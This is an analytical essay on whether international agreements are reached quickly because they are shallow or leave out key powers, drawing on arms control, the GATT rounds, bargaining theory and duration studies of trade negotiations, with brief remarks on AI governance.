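# Are International Agreements Reached Quickly Because They Are Shallow or Leave Out Major Powers?

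## What do speed, depth and holdout mean?

An international agreement is a commitment that governments make to one another. Some are treaties, which are binding under international law. Others are declarations, communiqués or plans of action, which carry political weight but no legal force. Raustiala noted in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) that the United Nations treaty database held more than fifty thousand entries by July 2005.

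Negotiating times vary widely. In 2002, the United States and Russia negotiated the Moscow Treaty, which limited their nuclear warheads, in under five months. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986 and created the World Trade Organization, took 91 months, according to *Why do trade negotiations take so long*, a VoxEU column by the economists Christoph Moser and Andrew Rose. When an agreement is reached sooner than observers expected, a common explanation is that it contains little.

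### The claim and its rivals

That explanation has three versions. The first is that governments agreed quickly because the text was nonbinding, so they didn't have to win over a parliament or worry about being taken to court. The second is that they agreed quickly because they kept the scope narrow and left out the contentious activities. The third is that the major powers most likely to object were absent. An agreement can fit one version without fitting the others. The Moscow Treaty, for example, was legally binding and both of the states that mattered signed it, so if weakness explains its speed, the weakness must be in what it required.

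All three versions assume that negotiators gave something up to get speed. This is a stronger claim than it may seem, because it implies that the same negotiators would have achieved more with more time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, a briefing for the US Congress, Russia entered the 2002 talks wanting the detailed counting rules of earlier treaties and the destruction of weapons withdrawn from service. The United States refused both. Russia apparently gave way in early May, and President Bush announced a deal on 13 May. But Russia may have given way to get a treaty at all, rather than to get one quickly. The Bush administration had not planned on a formal treaty with strict limits in the first place, and it is far from obvious that another year of talks would have changed its mind. If the real choice was between a thin treaty and no treaty, more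 time would not have produced a deeper one.

Two claims compete with the explanation. One is that quick agreements are often weak but don't have to stay weak. Governments can start with a thin agreement and deepen it, which means later increasing what it requires, covers or verifies. For example, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) points out that the mandate of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, grew under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

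The other rival view is that some agreements are fast for reasons unrelated to weakness, such as a recent disaster, a small number of governments negotiating, or work that officials did years earlier. In *What Makes International Agreements Work*, O'Brien and Gowan (2012) write that the G20, a club of large economies, could decide rapidly during the 2008 financial crisis because its members shared a sense of an urgent common problem. Cooperation faded once that sense did. The two rival views are compatible with each other and partly compatible with the claim they oppose, since an agreement could be quick because it was shallow and still deepen later.

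### Depth, form, scope and the rest

Depth is how far an agreement makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it, as defined in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). A shallow agreement requires little change in behaviour, whether or not it is legally binding. Nobody observes what governments would have done otherwise, so analysts have to estimate it, usually from the position on the day of signing or the trend before it, and the estimate can be very inaccurate.

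The Moscow Treaty was shallow even though it called for large cuts. Before it, each side had close to 6,000 warheads under the counting rules of the 1991 START treaty. The new limit was 1,700 to 2,200, a cut of roughly two thirds from the level at signing. But Bush had announced the same range on 13 November 2001, two months before the talks opened, as something the United States would do on its own. The Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance* explains that Russia's forces were also shrinking, for lack of money and for technical reasons. Part of the drop also came from a change in how warheads were counted. Under the START rules, the planned American force would have come to nearly 4,000.

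Legal form is whether a text is binding under international law or only a political commitment. Raustiala treats it as a yes-or-no property, whereas depth and monitoring come in degrees, and the three can combine in almost any way. In 2002 the United States and Russia bargained over form and content separately. Russia got the binding document it wanted, and Bush, who had thought a handshake would do, got nearly everything he wanted in the content. A binding treaty can therefore require almost nothing new. Agreements without legal force can also change what governments do. The Basel Accord of 1988 set a minimum level of capital for international banks, though Raustiala records the committee's own statement that its conclusions have no legal force. Governments wrote the minimum into their own banking rules anyway, and banks that fell short had to raise capital or cut back their lending.

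Scope is the range of activities an agreement covers. O'Brien and Gowan call it breadth and say that broad agreements are often shallow. The core UN human rights treaties, for example, cover many activities but seem to change little in the hardest cases. A narrow agreement can be deep, and a binding agreement can still leave a lot out. The Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence took about two years to negotiate, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). It imposes legal obligations on the states that ratify it, but it exempts national security systems and gives the private sector what the political analyst Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, calls a get-out clause.

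Verification is how parties check that others are complying. A binding text can lack this too. The Moscow Treaty had no provisions for assessing compliance and relied on the inspections under START, which expired in December 2009, about three years before the Moscow Treaty's warhead limits took effect at the end of 2012.

A key holdout is a state outside the agreement whose conduct largely decides whether the problem is solved. This depends on the state's part in the particular problem, so the country with the largest fishing fleet would be a key holdout from a fisheries treaty, while a landlocked country's absence would hardly affect the fish. The United States was a key holdout on climate because it never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and was then the largest emitter of greenhouse gases. Holdouts matter partly because of displacement, which happens when a restricted activity moves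 to a place or form that the agreement does not cover. Displacement is usually called leakage in climate policy, and O'Brien and Gowan give it as the reason a comprehensive deal on emissions would need to include every state.

For AI, frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, carry out most of the activity in question. Most of them are in the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or in China, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Either government would therefore be a key holdout if it stayed out of an AI agreement. Proposals already differ in how much they attempt. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes one camp that wants new treaties with their own international agencies, and another that thinks ratification is infeasible in the short to medium term and would rather coordinate through existing initiatives.

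Speed and depth also vary independently. The trade rounds under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, are unusually easy to compare because average tariff cuts give a rough measure of depth. The first round, at Geneva in 1947, took eight months and cut American tariffs by 26 percent on average. The next, at Annecy in 1949, also took eight months but cut them by only 3 percent. The Kennedy Round, which opened in 1963, took 42 months and cut tariffs across the industrial countries by 37 percent. Like the warhead figures, these cuts are measured from the levels then in force, not from what governments would have done anyway. Still, that weakness is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between Geneva and Annecy.

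### When the clock starts

Speed is the time from the start of formal negotiation to an agreed text, unless a sentence names another measure. This definition still leaves room for disagreement. The VoxEU column gives the length of the first Geneva round as six months in its text and eight in its table. In their own study of regional trade agreements, Moser and Rose counted from the day governments officially announced that talks would begin, which may be well before the talks started.

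The choice can change the figure by far more than a couple of months. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose it. By the end of September the IAEA's members had adopted two conventions, one requiring states to give early notice of a nuclear accident and the other setting out how to request and provide emergency help. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) called four months an "unusually short" time, though four months is one of several defensible figures.

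| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Government experts convene, 21 July 1986 | Experts agree both texts, 15 August 1986 | Under 4 weeks |
| IAEA board calls for the talks, 21 May 1986 | Experts agree both texts, 15 August 1986 | About 12 weeks |
| IAEA board calls for the talks, 21 May 1986 | Member states adopt the conventions, 26 September 1986 | About 4 months |
| IAEA issues guidelines on emergency assistance, 1984 | Member states adopt the conventions, 1986 | About 2 years |
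| IAEA draws up its first assistance plan, 1959 | Member states adopt the conventions, 1986 | 27 years |

The 1986 dates for the talks come from the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the report sent to member states with the drafts. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, an article in the agency's bulletin, gives the longer history and puts the drafting at five weeks.

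The 62 states that sent experts to Vienna in July could build on substantial work from earlier years. Four Nordic countries signed an assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963. An expert committee drew up model agreements, which the agency circulated in 1967. Guidelines followed in 1984 and 1985, one set on mutual assistance and one on which events to report and what to say about them. The Soviet Union helped draft the reporting guidelines, which became the basis of the notification convention. The IAEA's published record of the negotiation prints both sets of guidelines next to the working drafts.

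But the negotiators also narrowed the scope. The notification convention left out accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear-armed states promised, outside the text, to disclose any that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. It applied only to releases that were likely to cross a border and matter for another country's safety. Several governments wanted the convention to go further, and the conference passed their proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today". The case fits both the claim that speed came from narrow scope and the rival claim that it came from long preparation and a shock. How much each contributed can't be determined from this case alone.

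Speed also depends on whether it is measured to agreement or to implementation, since an agreement reached quickly may still be slow to change anything. The World Economic Forum (2016) reported calculations by the Peterson Institute for International Economics on 20 bilateral American trade deals, which took a year and a half on average to reach agreement and more than three and a half years to reach implementation.

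### Why a list of fast agreements cannot settle the matter

Testing the claim requires comparing fast agreements with slow ones, not just checking whether the fast ones are shallow. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) argues that studying only successes provides half the information needed. Her example is research on why some developing countries grew so fast, which had focused on Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had repressed or co-opted their trade unions during the boom years, and many scholars concluded that controlling labour helps growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on labour repression and found that the relationship with growth from 1960 to 1982 disappeared. Repression accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in growth, and growth was very slightly lower where repression was higher. Slow-growing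 countries had repressed their unions just as often as fast-growing ones.

The same thing can happen with treaties. Suppose a researcher judges 16 of 20 fast agreements to be shallow, then examines 80 slow agreements and gets the results below. The counts are invented.

| Invented counts | Shallow | Deep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Slow | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

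In this imaginary world, four fifths of both fast and slow agreements are shallow. Shallow and deep agreements are equally likely to be fast, at one in five, so shallowness does nothing to explain speed. If the fast agreements stayed the same but 24 of the slow ones were shallow and 56 were deep, shallowness would help explain speed: 40 percent of shallow agreements would be fast, against about 7 percent of deep ones.

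Choosing cases by something that is only correlated with speed has a similar effect. When Geddes looked at East Asia alone, where growth was unusually high, repression seemed to account for 56 percent of the variation in growth. A study limited to agreements made after disasters would run the same risk, because disasters push negotiators to move faster regardless of what the agreement contains.

Even a full table would not prove that anyone accepted a shallower agreement to finish sooner. Governments that already want the same thing can agree quickly, and their agreement will be shallow by definition because it commits them only to what they were going to do anyway. Speed and shallowness would then be correlated without either causing the other.

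Tables of agreements also leave out talks that never produced one. The Doha Round of world trade negotiations had lasted more than ten years with no end in sight when Moser and Rose wrote about it. If demanding negotiations are more likely to stall or collapse, counting only those that finished makes deep agreements look quicker to reach than they are.

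## Why might shallow terms make agreement faster?

Governments have less reason to fight over terms that will change little. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gave this intuition a formal basis, although the agreements in his model differed in how long they would last and how well governments would keep to them, not in how much they required.

### Bargaining first, enforcement second

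Many theorists at the time treated international cooperation as a repeated prisoners' dilemma. In this game, both sides do better if both keep a deal than if neither does, but each does better still by cheating while the other complies. Cooperation can survive if the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other and can retaliate. This suggested that governments would cooperate more readily the more they cared about the future. Fearon objected that governments can almost always choose among several deals that they would all prefer to no deal, but that they rank those deals differently. In his account, they have to agree on one before they can enforce it.

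Bargaining depends on what both sides expect from enforcement. Suppose the United States wants a trade deal in which France lowers a particular barrier, and France wants the same deal without that concession. If neither version would hold, perhaps because cheating would be hard to detect, neither side has a reason to bargain seriously, and Fearon expects vague commitments, a framework for further talks, or no talks at all. If only one version would hold, the government that dislikes it should accept it immediately, because the alternative is nothing. A long standoff can arise only if both versions would hold. The loser would then live with the worse terms for years, so each side has a reason to wait for the other to give way.

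Governments may agree quickly on weak terms because they care little which version they get, or because they don't expect anyone to comply. Strong enforcement can both speed up agreement, by making a deal safer to sign, and slow it down, by giving governments more to gain from winning the argument over its terms.

### A worked example

Fearon modelled the bargaining as a war of attrition, a contest in which holding out harms both sides and the first to quit loses. Suppose the two sides are alike. Each gains v from getting its preferred terms instead of the other side's, and loses c for each month of delay, compared with accepting the other side's terms today.

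In the symmetric equilibrium, each side is indifferent between giving way now and waiting slightly longer. A side that waits loses c per month but gains v if the other side gives way in the meantime, so the loss and gain balance only if the other side gives way at a rate of c/v per month. Both sides give way at this rate, so the standoff ends at a rate of 2c/v per month, and the expected delay is v/(2c) months.

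| Gain from preferred terms (v) | Monthly cost of delay (c) | Expected delay | Chance of agreement within 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 3 months | 63% |
| 60 | 1 | 30 months | 10% |
| 60 | 10 | 3 months | 63% |

The first two rows show how lower stakes speed up agreement. Stakes can be low because the terms require little or because they won't last. Ignoring discounting, an advantage worth 1 a month is worth 6 over six months and 60 over five years. In an example from Fearon, the preferred terms are 20 percent better, leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year, and the average delay is one year. If leaders were more patient and discounted by 5 percent, the delay would be two years by the same formula.

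In the third row the stakes are still 60, but delay is ten times as harmful, and the expected wait falls back to three months. Urgency can therefore speed up agreement on demanding terms as much as weakening the terms can. Only the ratio of v to c affects the timing, so we can't tell from the length of a single negotiation which of them changed. This makes the Chernobyl conventions hard to interpret, because they were both urgent and narrow in scope.

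The cost of delay in the third row includes the benefits that a government forgoes by not accepting the other side's version. If a deeper agreement made both versions ten times as valuable, and having neither ten times as costly, v and c would rise together and the delay would not change. In this model, depth slows agreement only when it increases the dispute over who gets what by a larger factor than it increases the cost of having no agreement. Governments could quickly agree on a treaty that imposes heavy burdens if they all badly needed it and had little to dispute about how to share those burdens.

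The delays in the table are averages, and actual waits would vary widely. About one in ten of the high-stakes negotiations in the second row would finish within three months by luck. Urgency doesn't reduce the expected loss from waiting, which is 30 for each side in both the second row (30 months at 1 per month) and the third (3 months at 10 per month).

### What the model leaves out

The most restrictive assumption in Fearon's model is that only two deals are available, whereas real negotiators can usually compromise between them. When negotiators can offer any compromise and know exactly how much each side values it, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement, however patient the governments are. When each side is unsure what the other will accept, some models predict long delays and others almost none. Fearon acknowledges that the theory gives no clear answer. Even in his own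 model, the formula describes the slowest equilibrium, and in others one side may give way on the first day.

He also worked through a version in which neither government knows how much delay hurts the other. A government that is hurt less by delay then holds out longer to prove that it can, and tends to get its way. The average delay still grows as both sides become more patient.

The model has two parties, each acting as a single decision-maker. With more than two parties, a government that holds out risks being excluded from a deal among the others, which gives it a reason to settle. Some delay has causes other than holding out, and Fearon lists the complexity of the subject, scientific disagreement and the time it takes to build support at home.

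His evidence consists of examples. Territorial settlements, which governments expect to last, often follow long stalemates, whereas central banks that want to prop up a currency for a few weeks agree quickly. He did not test the prediction systematically, partly because how much a government cares about the future is hard to measure. Statistical studies of negotiating time are a more direct test.

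His trade examples suggest that a deadline works differently from a steady monthly cost. In the Kennedy Round, negotiators made the decisive concessions only in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. The deadline ended the talks but gave everyone a reason to withhold concessions until then. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while each waited for the other to move on farm subsidies.

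### Compliance and shallow treaties

Downs and colleagues discuss shallowness in answering a different question, whether treaties need punishments. Governments seem to keep most of their treaty commitments, even though treaties rarely punish violations. Downs and colleagues argue that governments mostly choose treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, so their compliance doesn't show that punishment is unnecessary. They compare that inference to that of a school board member who finds few mistakes in an orchestra's playing after a 75 percent cut in rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals don't matter, even though the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

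Governments might avoid deeper tariff cuts because they are harder to enforce. In a model of two countries with 100 percent tariffs, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty as the agreed cut grows, so the threatened punishment has to grow as well. A 5 percent cut holds in the model if cheating would bring two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

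Downs and colleagues found the same pattern in arms control. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1972 froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at existing levels, counting those the Soviet Union was still building, and let both countries add submarine-launched missiles. SALT II required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues admit that some later treaties don't fit the pattern. START, for instance, cut warheads by 40 percent without any provision for punishing violations. But they argue that these cuts may be less deep than they look, because the Soviet system that would have built those weapons no longer existed.

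None of this concerns negotiating time, but combined with Fearon's model it suggests why deep agreements might take longer to negotiate. Deep commitments need strong enforcement, and strong enforcement gives states reason to bargain harder over the terms. But the two parts of this argument come from scholars who disagreed about the main obstacle. Fearon pointed out that Downs and colleagues had not shown that American and Soviet leaders wanted deeper cuts and gave them up for lack of enforcement. He thought bargaining was the larger problem. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was holding out for better terms. He argued in a memo that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return.

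The 1996 article does not report a correlation between depth and enforcement, because strongly enforced agreements were too rare. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) reports a correlation of 0.74 across 50 multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Downs and his colleagues scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth, which they estimated from how much behaviour had changed between the signing and recent published accounts of the agreement's effects. Thirty-five of the agreements had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only nonbinding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten provided for specific sanctions, fines or enforcement under domestic law.

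That is a strong correlation, but Downs himself called the depth measure crude. It uses the day of signing as its baseline, and it measures results rather than requirements. The correlation could therefore arise because enforcement made agreements work, and not only because governments attached enforcement to demanding terms. An agreement that began shallow and deepened over the years would score as deep. The correlation is at best indirect evidence about speed, since the scores don't measure how long any of the 50 agreements took to negotiate.

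### The managerial school's answer

Downs and colleagues were criticising what they called the managerial school, which regards noncompliance as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), one of the school's main statements, came out three years before the critique but contains arguments that could help answer it.

Chayes and Chayes's view is consistent with governments signing treaties that suit them. No state is bound without its consent, and they regard the long process of drafting and consultation as a way of fitting the text to the interests of the states it will bind. They would therefore expect good compliance, but they don't equate compliance with success. They note that members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance &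 Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, adds that for most of the whaling treaties' history the quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Later evidence suggests that the Soviet Union exceeded even those quotas and falsified its figures.

Chayes and Chayes's more serious challenge concerns the baseline, because they argue that governments partly discover what they want by negotiating. If so, a treaty can look shallow when it is signed because the talks have already changed what its parties intend to do. Downs and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as shallow, partly because most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before governments ratified it. But the first international conference on the subject met in 1977. If a decade of meetings helped persuade governments and manufacturers to act, some of those early cuts should count as effects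 of the agreement. It is hard to establish how much the meetings helped, since American producers were also developing substitutes in response to the scientific evidence.

The two camps also explain the same successes differently. Early international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but ships discharged from three to more than thirty times the legal amount. Rules negotiated in 1978 instead required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Managerialists emphasise that inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The disagreement matters for speed because sanctions are contentious to negotiate. If easy inspection was enough to secure compliance, negotiators could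 adopt some demanding terms without sanctions. The tanker case can't settle the disagreement because easy inspection and the power to detain ships were introduced together.

### What soft law saves

Soft law is the usual term for commitments that lack the full force of a treaty. In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson argued that governments may choose such commitments to avoid a formal and visible pledge, avoid ratification, stay free to renegotiate, or reach agreement quickly. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal used the term more broadly in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), where a text can be soft because it is nonbinding, is imprecisely worded, or gives no court or other body the power to interpret and apply it. Each kind of softness makes agreement easier to reach and lets a government keep more control.

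In the model, softness mainly lowers v. A government that can easily leave or renegotiate loses less by accepting the other side's terms, so it has less reason to hold out. But this depends on what governments expect to happen rather than on legal form. The Basel Accord, for example, was nonbinding but still changed what banks had to do. When everyone expects a nonbinding text to be followed, governments have almost as much reason to fight over it as over a treaty.

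The time saved by skipping ratification is also easy to overstate. Ratification comes after governments have agreed the text, so skipping it can shorten negotiations only indirectly, by sparing negotiators from having to win over legislators before they make an offer. Binding agreements also don't always need a full ratification vote. In the United States a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, but Chayes and Chayes note that presidents conclude the great majority of the country's other binding international agreements under authority from Congress, and some on their own.

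Much of the domestic work would remain even if an agreement didn't need a legislature's approval. Before the talks on the 1985 ozone convention, the State Department had to clear the American position with the departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA, the trade representative, the budget office and several others. A nonbinding text on a subject that affected as many agencies would probably need similar clearance.

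Raustiala argues in a 2005 article on form and substance that governments that insist on a legally binding text may get it by weakening what it requires or how anyone checks compliance. Binding agreements can then be reached quickly for the same reason as nonbinding ones, as the Moscow Treaty was.

### Leaving the hardest points for later

Negotiators can also save time by leaving out the most contentious issue. By July 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how many on-site inspections the Soviet Union would allow or how inspectors would conduct them. They then turned to a treaty that did not cover underground tests. Each country could detect the other's tests in the atmosphere without inspectors, so they no longer had to settle the inspection dispute, and they signed on 5 August. The limited ban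 took weeks from the start of serious work on it, or six years from the start of the test-ban talks.

Negotiators can also leave the issue in the text but word it vaguely. Downs suspects that they often do this on purpose, to get political credit for an agreement they could not otherwise have reached. Clarifying the wording later may be difficult because the disagreement that made it vague is still there.

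A third option is to leave the question to a body that the agreement creates. The founding articles of the International Monetary Fund, which took effect in December 1945, let the fund's governing body interpret them. In February 1952, that body used this power to rule on whether the fund could attach economic conditions to its loans. Chayes and Chayes give other examples, such as technical annexes that parties can change by vote. These arrangements avoid formal amendment, which is slow and which a dissatisfied government can block by refusing to ratify.

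Under the war of attrition formula, postponing an issue brings part of the agreement forward without shortening the total time. The dispute worth 60, with a monthly cost of delay of 1, has an expected delay of 30 months. If one issue accounts for 54 of the 60, postponing it cuts the expected delay for the rest to 3 months, but the issue itself would take another 27, for the same total of 30. If the early text also relieves the pressure to act, so that the monthly cost of further delay drops to 0.5, the postponed issue would take an expected 54 months.

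The remaining issue may become easier to settle for other reasons. Some scholars, whom Downs calls transformationalists, recommend making first commitments as soft and unthreatening as possible because they believe that taking part will change what governments want. Technology can also help. Reconnaissance satellites let the two superpowers count each other's missiles, which made the SALT negotiations possible while the Soviet Union still refused to admit inspectors. But underground tests were set aside in 1963, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests did not open for signature until 1996.

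## Do studies of many agreements find that depth or membership costs time?

Several researchers have timed large numbers of negotiations and compared the resulting agreements. Most of this work is about trade, because governments sign many similar trade agreements and news reports usually give the talks' start and end dates. The studies mostly find that talks take longer when more countries take part. Their findings on depth are less consistent, partly because each researcher measured it differently.

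### More countries, longer talks

Moser and Rose timed the negotiations for 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found that they took 28 months on average. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying how long something lasts. It estimates the rate at which ongoing talks end and how that rate varies with features such as the number of countries.

The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of partners was −0.642, with a standard error of 0.13. Doubling the number of partners, for example from four to eight, therefore lowers the rate at which talks finish by about 36 percent (2^−0.642 ≈ 0.64). If the rate were constant over time, which the model doesn't require, a negotiation expected to take 28 months would take about 44 with twice as many partners. Talks that spanned more than one region finished at about half the rate of talks within a region,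 even with the number of countries held constant.

Mölders (2016), in *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, also found that bilateral talks were significantly faster than talks among three or more countries. But governments choose whom to negotiate with, and they may prefer a small group because its members already want similar things. If so, some of the time saved comes from this prior agreement, and adding or removing a country at random would change the length of talks by less than the observed difference.

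These results also don't distinguish between countries, whereas the claim about absent major powers depends on which countries are missing. There is little evidence on that. In Moser and Rose's data, talks that included the United States or the European Union finished somewhat faster than others, but neither difference was statistically significant. In an earlier version of the same research, Mölders (2012) found that talks took significantly longer when the European Union took part. Neither result shows what would have happened if a major power had left a particular negotiation.

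### Deeper terms and longer talks

Moser and Rose measured content only crudely, by whether an agreement covered services as well as goods. Agreements that covered both took no longer. The coefficient was 0.217, which points towards faster talks, but the standard error was 0.28. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a rate of concluding talks 28 percent lower to one more than twice as high, so a sizeable effect in either direction is possible. The measure is also closer to scope than to depth, since an agreement can mention services without opening them to much foreign competition.

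Mölders came closer to measuring depth by counting the provisions in each agreement that went beyond World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, either by going further on subjects the WTO already covered or by adding new ones. Agreements with more of these provisions took significantly longer to negotiate and ratify. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016) report that Mölders's sample had 107 agreements. Their own draft study, *Seal the Deal?*, timed 198 trade negotiations begun or concluded after 1990.

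Lechner and Wüthrich tried to measure how much of each agreement was new to the countries signing it. In the version published in 2018, they used 152 yes-or-no provisions in seven areas, including services, investment and public procurement. They checked which provisions each country had already accepted in an earlier trade agreement and calculated the share that would be new. An agreement that only repeated old commitments would score zero, however many it contained. The talks took 26 days for India and Sri Lanka and nearly 14 years for Australia and South Korea, with a median of about 21 months.

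Among democracies, every additional 10 percentage points of new commitments was associated with an average delay of 279 days. Among less democratic countries, new commitments had no significant effect. Lechner and Wüthrich argue that democratic leaders spend longer negotiating exceptions because voters can punish them for unfamiliar terms. In the talks on the North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, Canada held out until the final days for the right to screen large foreign investments. The delays were concentrated in services, investment and intellectual property, which all involve domestic regulation. New commitments on public procurement and competition policy did not significantly slow democracies down.

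In one of their checks, they replaced the share of new commitments with a count of everything in the agreement, and the effect disappeared. Long lists of demanding provisions didn't slow democracies down if the governments had accepted them before. This supports defining depth by what an agreement changes rather than how much it contains, and it may explain why Moser and Rose found no effect when they looked at coverage alone. It is harder to reconcile with Mölders's result, because Mölders counted provisions beyond WTO rules whether or not the parties had already accepted them elsewhere.

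The 279 days are not necessarily an effect of depth. Lechner and Wüthrich scored the agreements as signed, so long talks may have produced ambitious terms by giving negotiators time to add more. Some estimates also changed between the 2016 draft and the published version. In the draft, countries whose earlier agreements differed greatly took no longer to reach a deal, but in the published version they took longer. Both versions report the finding about democracies and new commitments, though the draft expresses it differently, with democracies faster than other countries until about 19 percent of the commitments were new.

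Provisions are also an imperfect measure of how much an agreement changes behaviour. A government may have liberalised under its own laws before it signed, in which case a "new" commitment changes nothing, or it may sign and not comply. Besedeš, Moreno-Cruz and Nitsch (2024) found that shallow trade agreements had larger effects than deep ones on how long trading relationships last. That is only one kind of effect, but it is a reason not to assume that the agreements with the most provisions change the most.

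Lechner and Wüthrich found that talks were shorter when the agreement had escape clauses that let governments temporarily restore protection, for example through duties on unfairly cheap imports. Talks were longer when the agreement set strict conditions for using those clauses. Both results are what bargaining theory would suggest.

Wüthrich (2020), in *Seeking Domestic Approval*, studied how long countries took to ratify 270 trade agreements after signing them and found that depth had no effect. Ratification took longer when more countries had to ratify and when domestic law set stricter requirements. Mölders, by contrast, found that deeper agreements took longer both to negotiate and to ratify. Wüthrich suggests that negotiators anticipate trouble at home and deal with it during the talks. If so, depth could lengthen negotiation without lengthening ratification, and a study of ratification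 alone would miss the effect.

Moser and Rose, like Lechner and Wüthrich, studied only signed agreements, so failed talks are missing and depth may seem to slow negotiations less than it does. This reflects their choice of data more than a limit of the method, since models of this kind can include unfinished talks by recording that they lasted at least a certain number of months. But some talks stall for reasons unrelated to their terms, as when China postponed its trade talks with Norway in 2010 after the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize.

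### Eight rounds of tariff cuts

The GATT rounds can be compared by their tariff cuts instead of their provisions. The dates and numbers of governments below come from Moser and Rose's paper. The tariff cuts and the second count of months come from their VoxEU column.

| Round | Dates | Months, from the dates | Months, in the column | Average tariff cut | Governments taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
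| Geneva I | Apr 1947 to Oct 1947 | 6 | 8 | 26% | 23 |
| Annecy | Apr 1949 to Aug 1949 | 4 | 8 | 3% | 13 |
| Torquay | Sep 1950 to Apr 1951 | 7 | 8 | 4% | 38 |
| Geneva II | Jan 1955 to May 1956 | 16 | 16 | 3% | 26 |
| Dillon | Sep 1960 to Jul 1962 | 22 | 10 | 4% | 26 |
| Kennedy | May 1964 to Jun 1967 | 37 | 42 | 37% | 62 |
| Tokyo | Sep 1973 to Nov 1979 | 74 | 74 | 33% | 102 |
| Uruguay | Sep 1986 to Apr 1994 | 91 | 91 | 38% | 123 |

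The two counts of months disagree for at least half of the rounds, depending on how large a difference counts as disagreement. For 1947, six months is the better figure because it matches the opening and closing dates. The column's table gives eight months for each of the first three rounds, but they ran for six, four and seven, so eight looks like a rough figure for all three.

The column's table also lists 19 members for 1947, while its text mentions 23 participants. Twenty-three governments negotiated at Geneva, but some never formally joined the GATT, which began operating in 1948. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge 2021), a study of how the GATT and WTO changed as they grew, lists ten that joined in the first half of 1948, seven in the second half and one in 1949. That makes 18, one fewer than in the column's table. The study lists the other five, Burma,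 China, Czechoslovakia, Lebanon and Syria, as taking part without officially joining.

These corrections don't change the broad pattern. The four rounds after Geneva I were short and cut tariffs by 3 or 4 percent, while the last three were all longer and cut tariffs by a third or more. Four of the five short rounds therefore had shallow results, and the exception was Geneva I in 1947.

Across all eight rounds, a round's length has a correlation of 0.75 with the size of its tariff cut and 0.98 with the number of governments taking part. Holding the number of governments constant removes the link between length and tariff cuts. This favours membership over depth as the explanation for slow talks, but eight cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and membership grew along with almost everything else in world trade over those decades. The long rounds also show little gain from extra time. The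 Uruguay Round took more than twice as long as the Kennedy Round and cut tariffs by about the same percentage.

Percentage cuts are also hard to compare across fifty years, because a cut of 38 percent removes less when tariffs are already low. If the figures formed a single series starting at 100 before the first round, Geneva would have removed 26 points and the Uruguay Round about 10. This is rough because the first five figures cover only American tariffs, while the last three cover those of the industrial countries. Tariff cuts also don't measure much of what the Uruguay Round did, including new agreements on services and intellectual property.

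The 1947 cuts may have been quick because they were easy. Bearce and colleagues quote the economists Will Martin and Patrick Messerlin, who pointed out that tariffs were very high after the Second World War and that governments had a strong incentive to make some easy cuts and establish a track record. For the same reason, a first agreement on a neglected problem can sometimes achieve a lot quickly. The next one may not, as negotiators found at Annecy in 1949.

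In *Democracy and Accession to GATT/WTO*, Wong and Yu measured how long countries took to join. Those that applied to the GATT before 1995 took longer than those that applied to the WTO afterwards, even though the WTO's rules covered more. This is weak evidence against the idea that deeper commitments always take longer to accept, because the applicants were different countries and joining an existing agreement is a different task from writing one.

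### Timing outside trade

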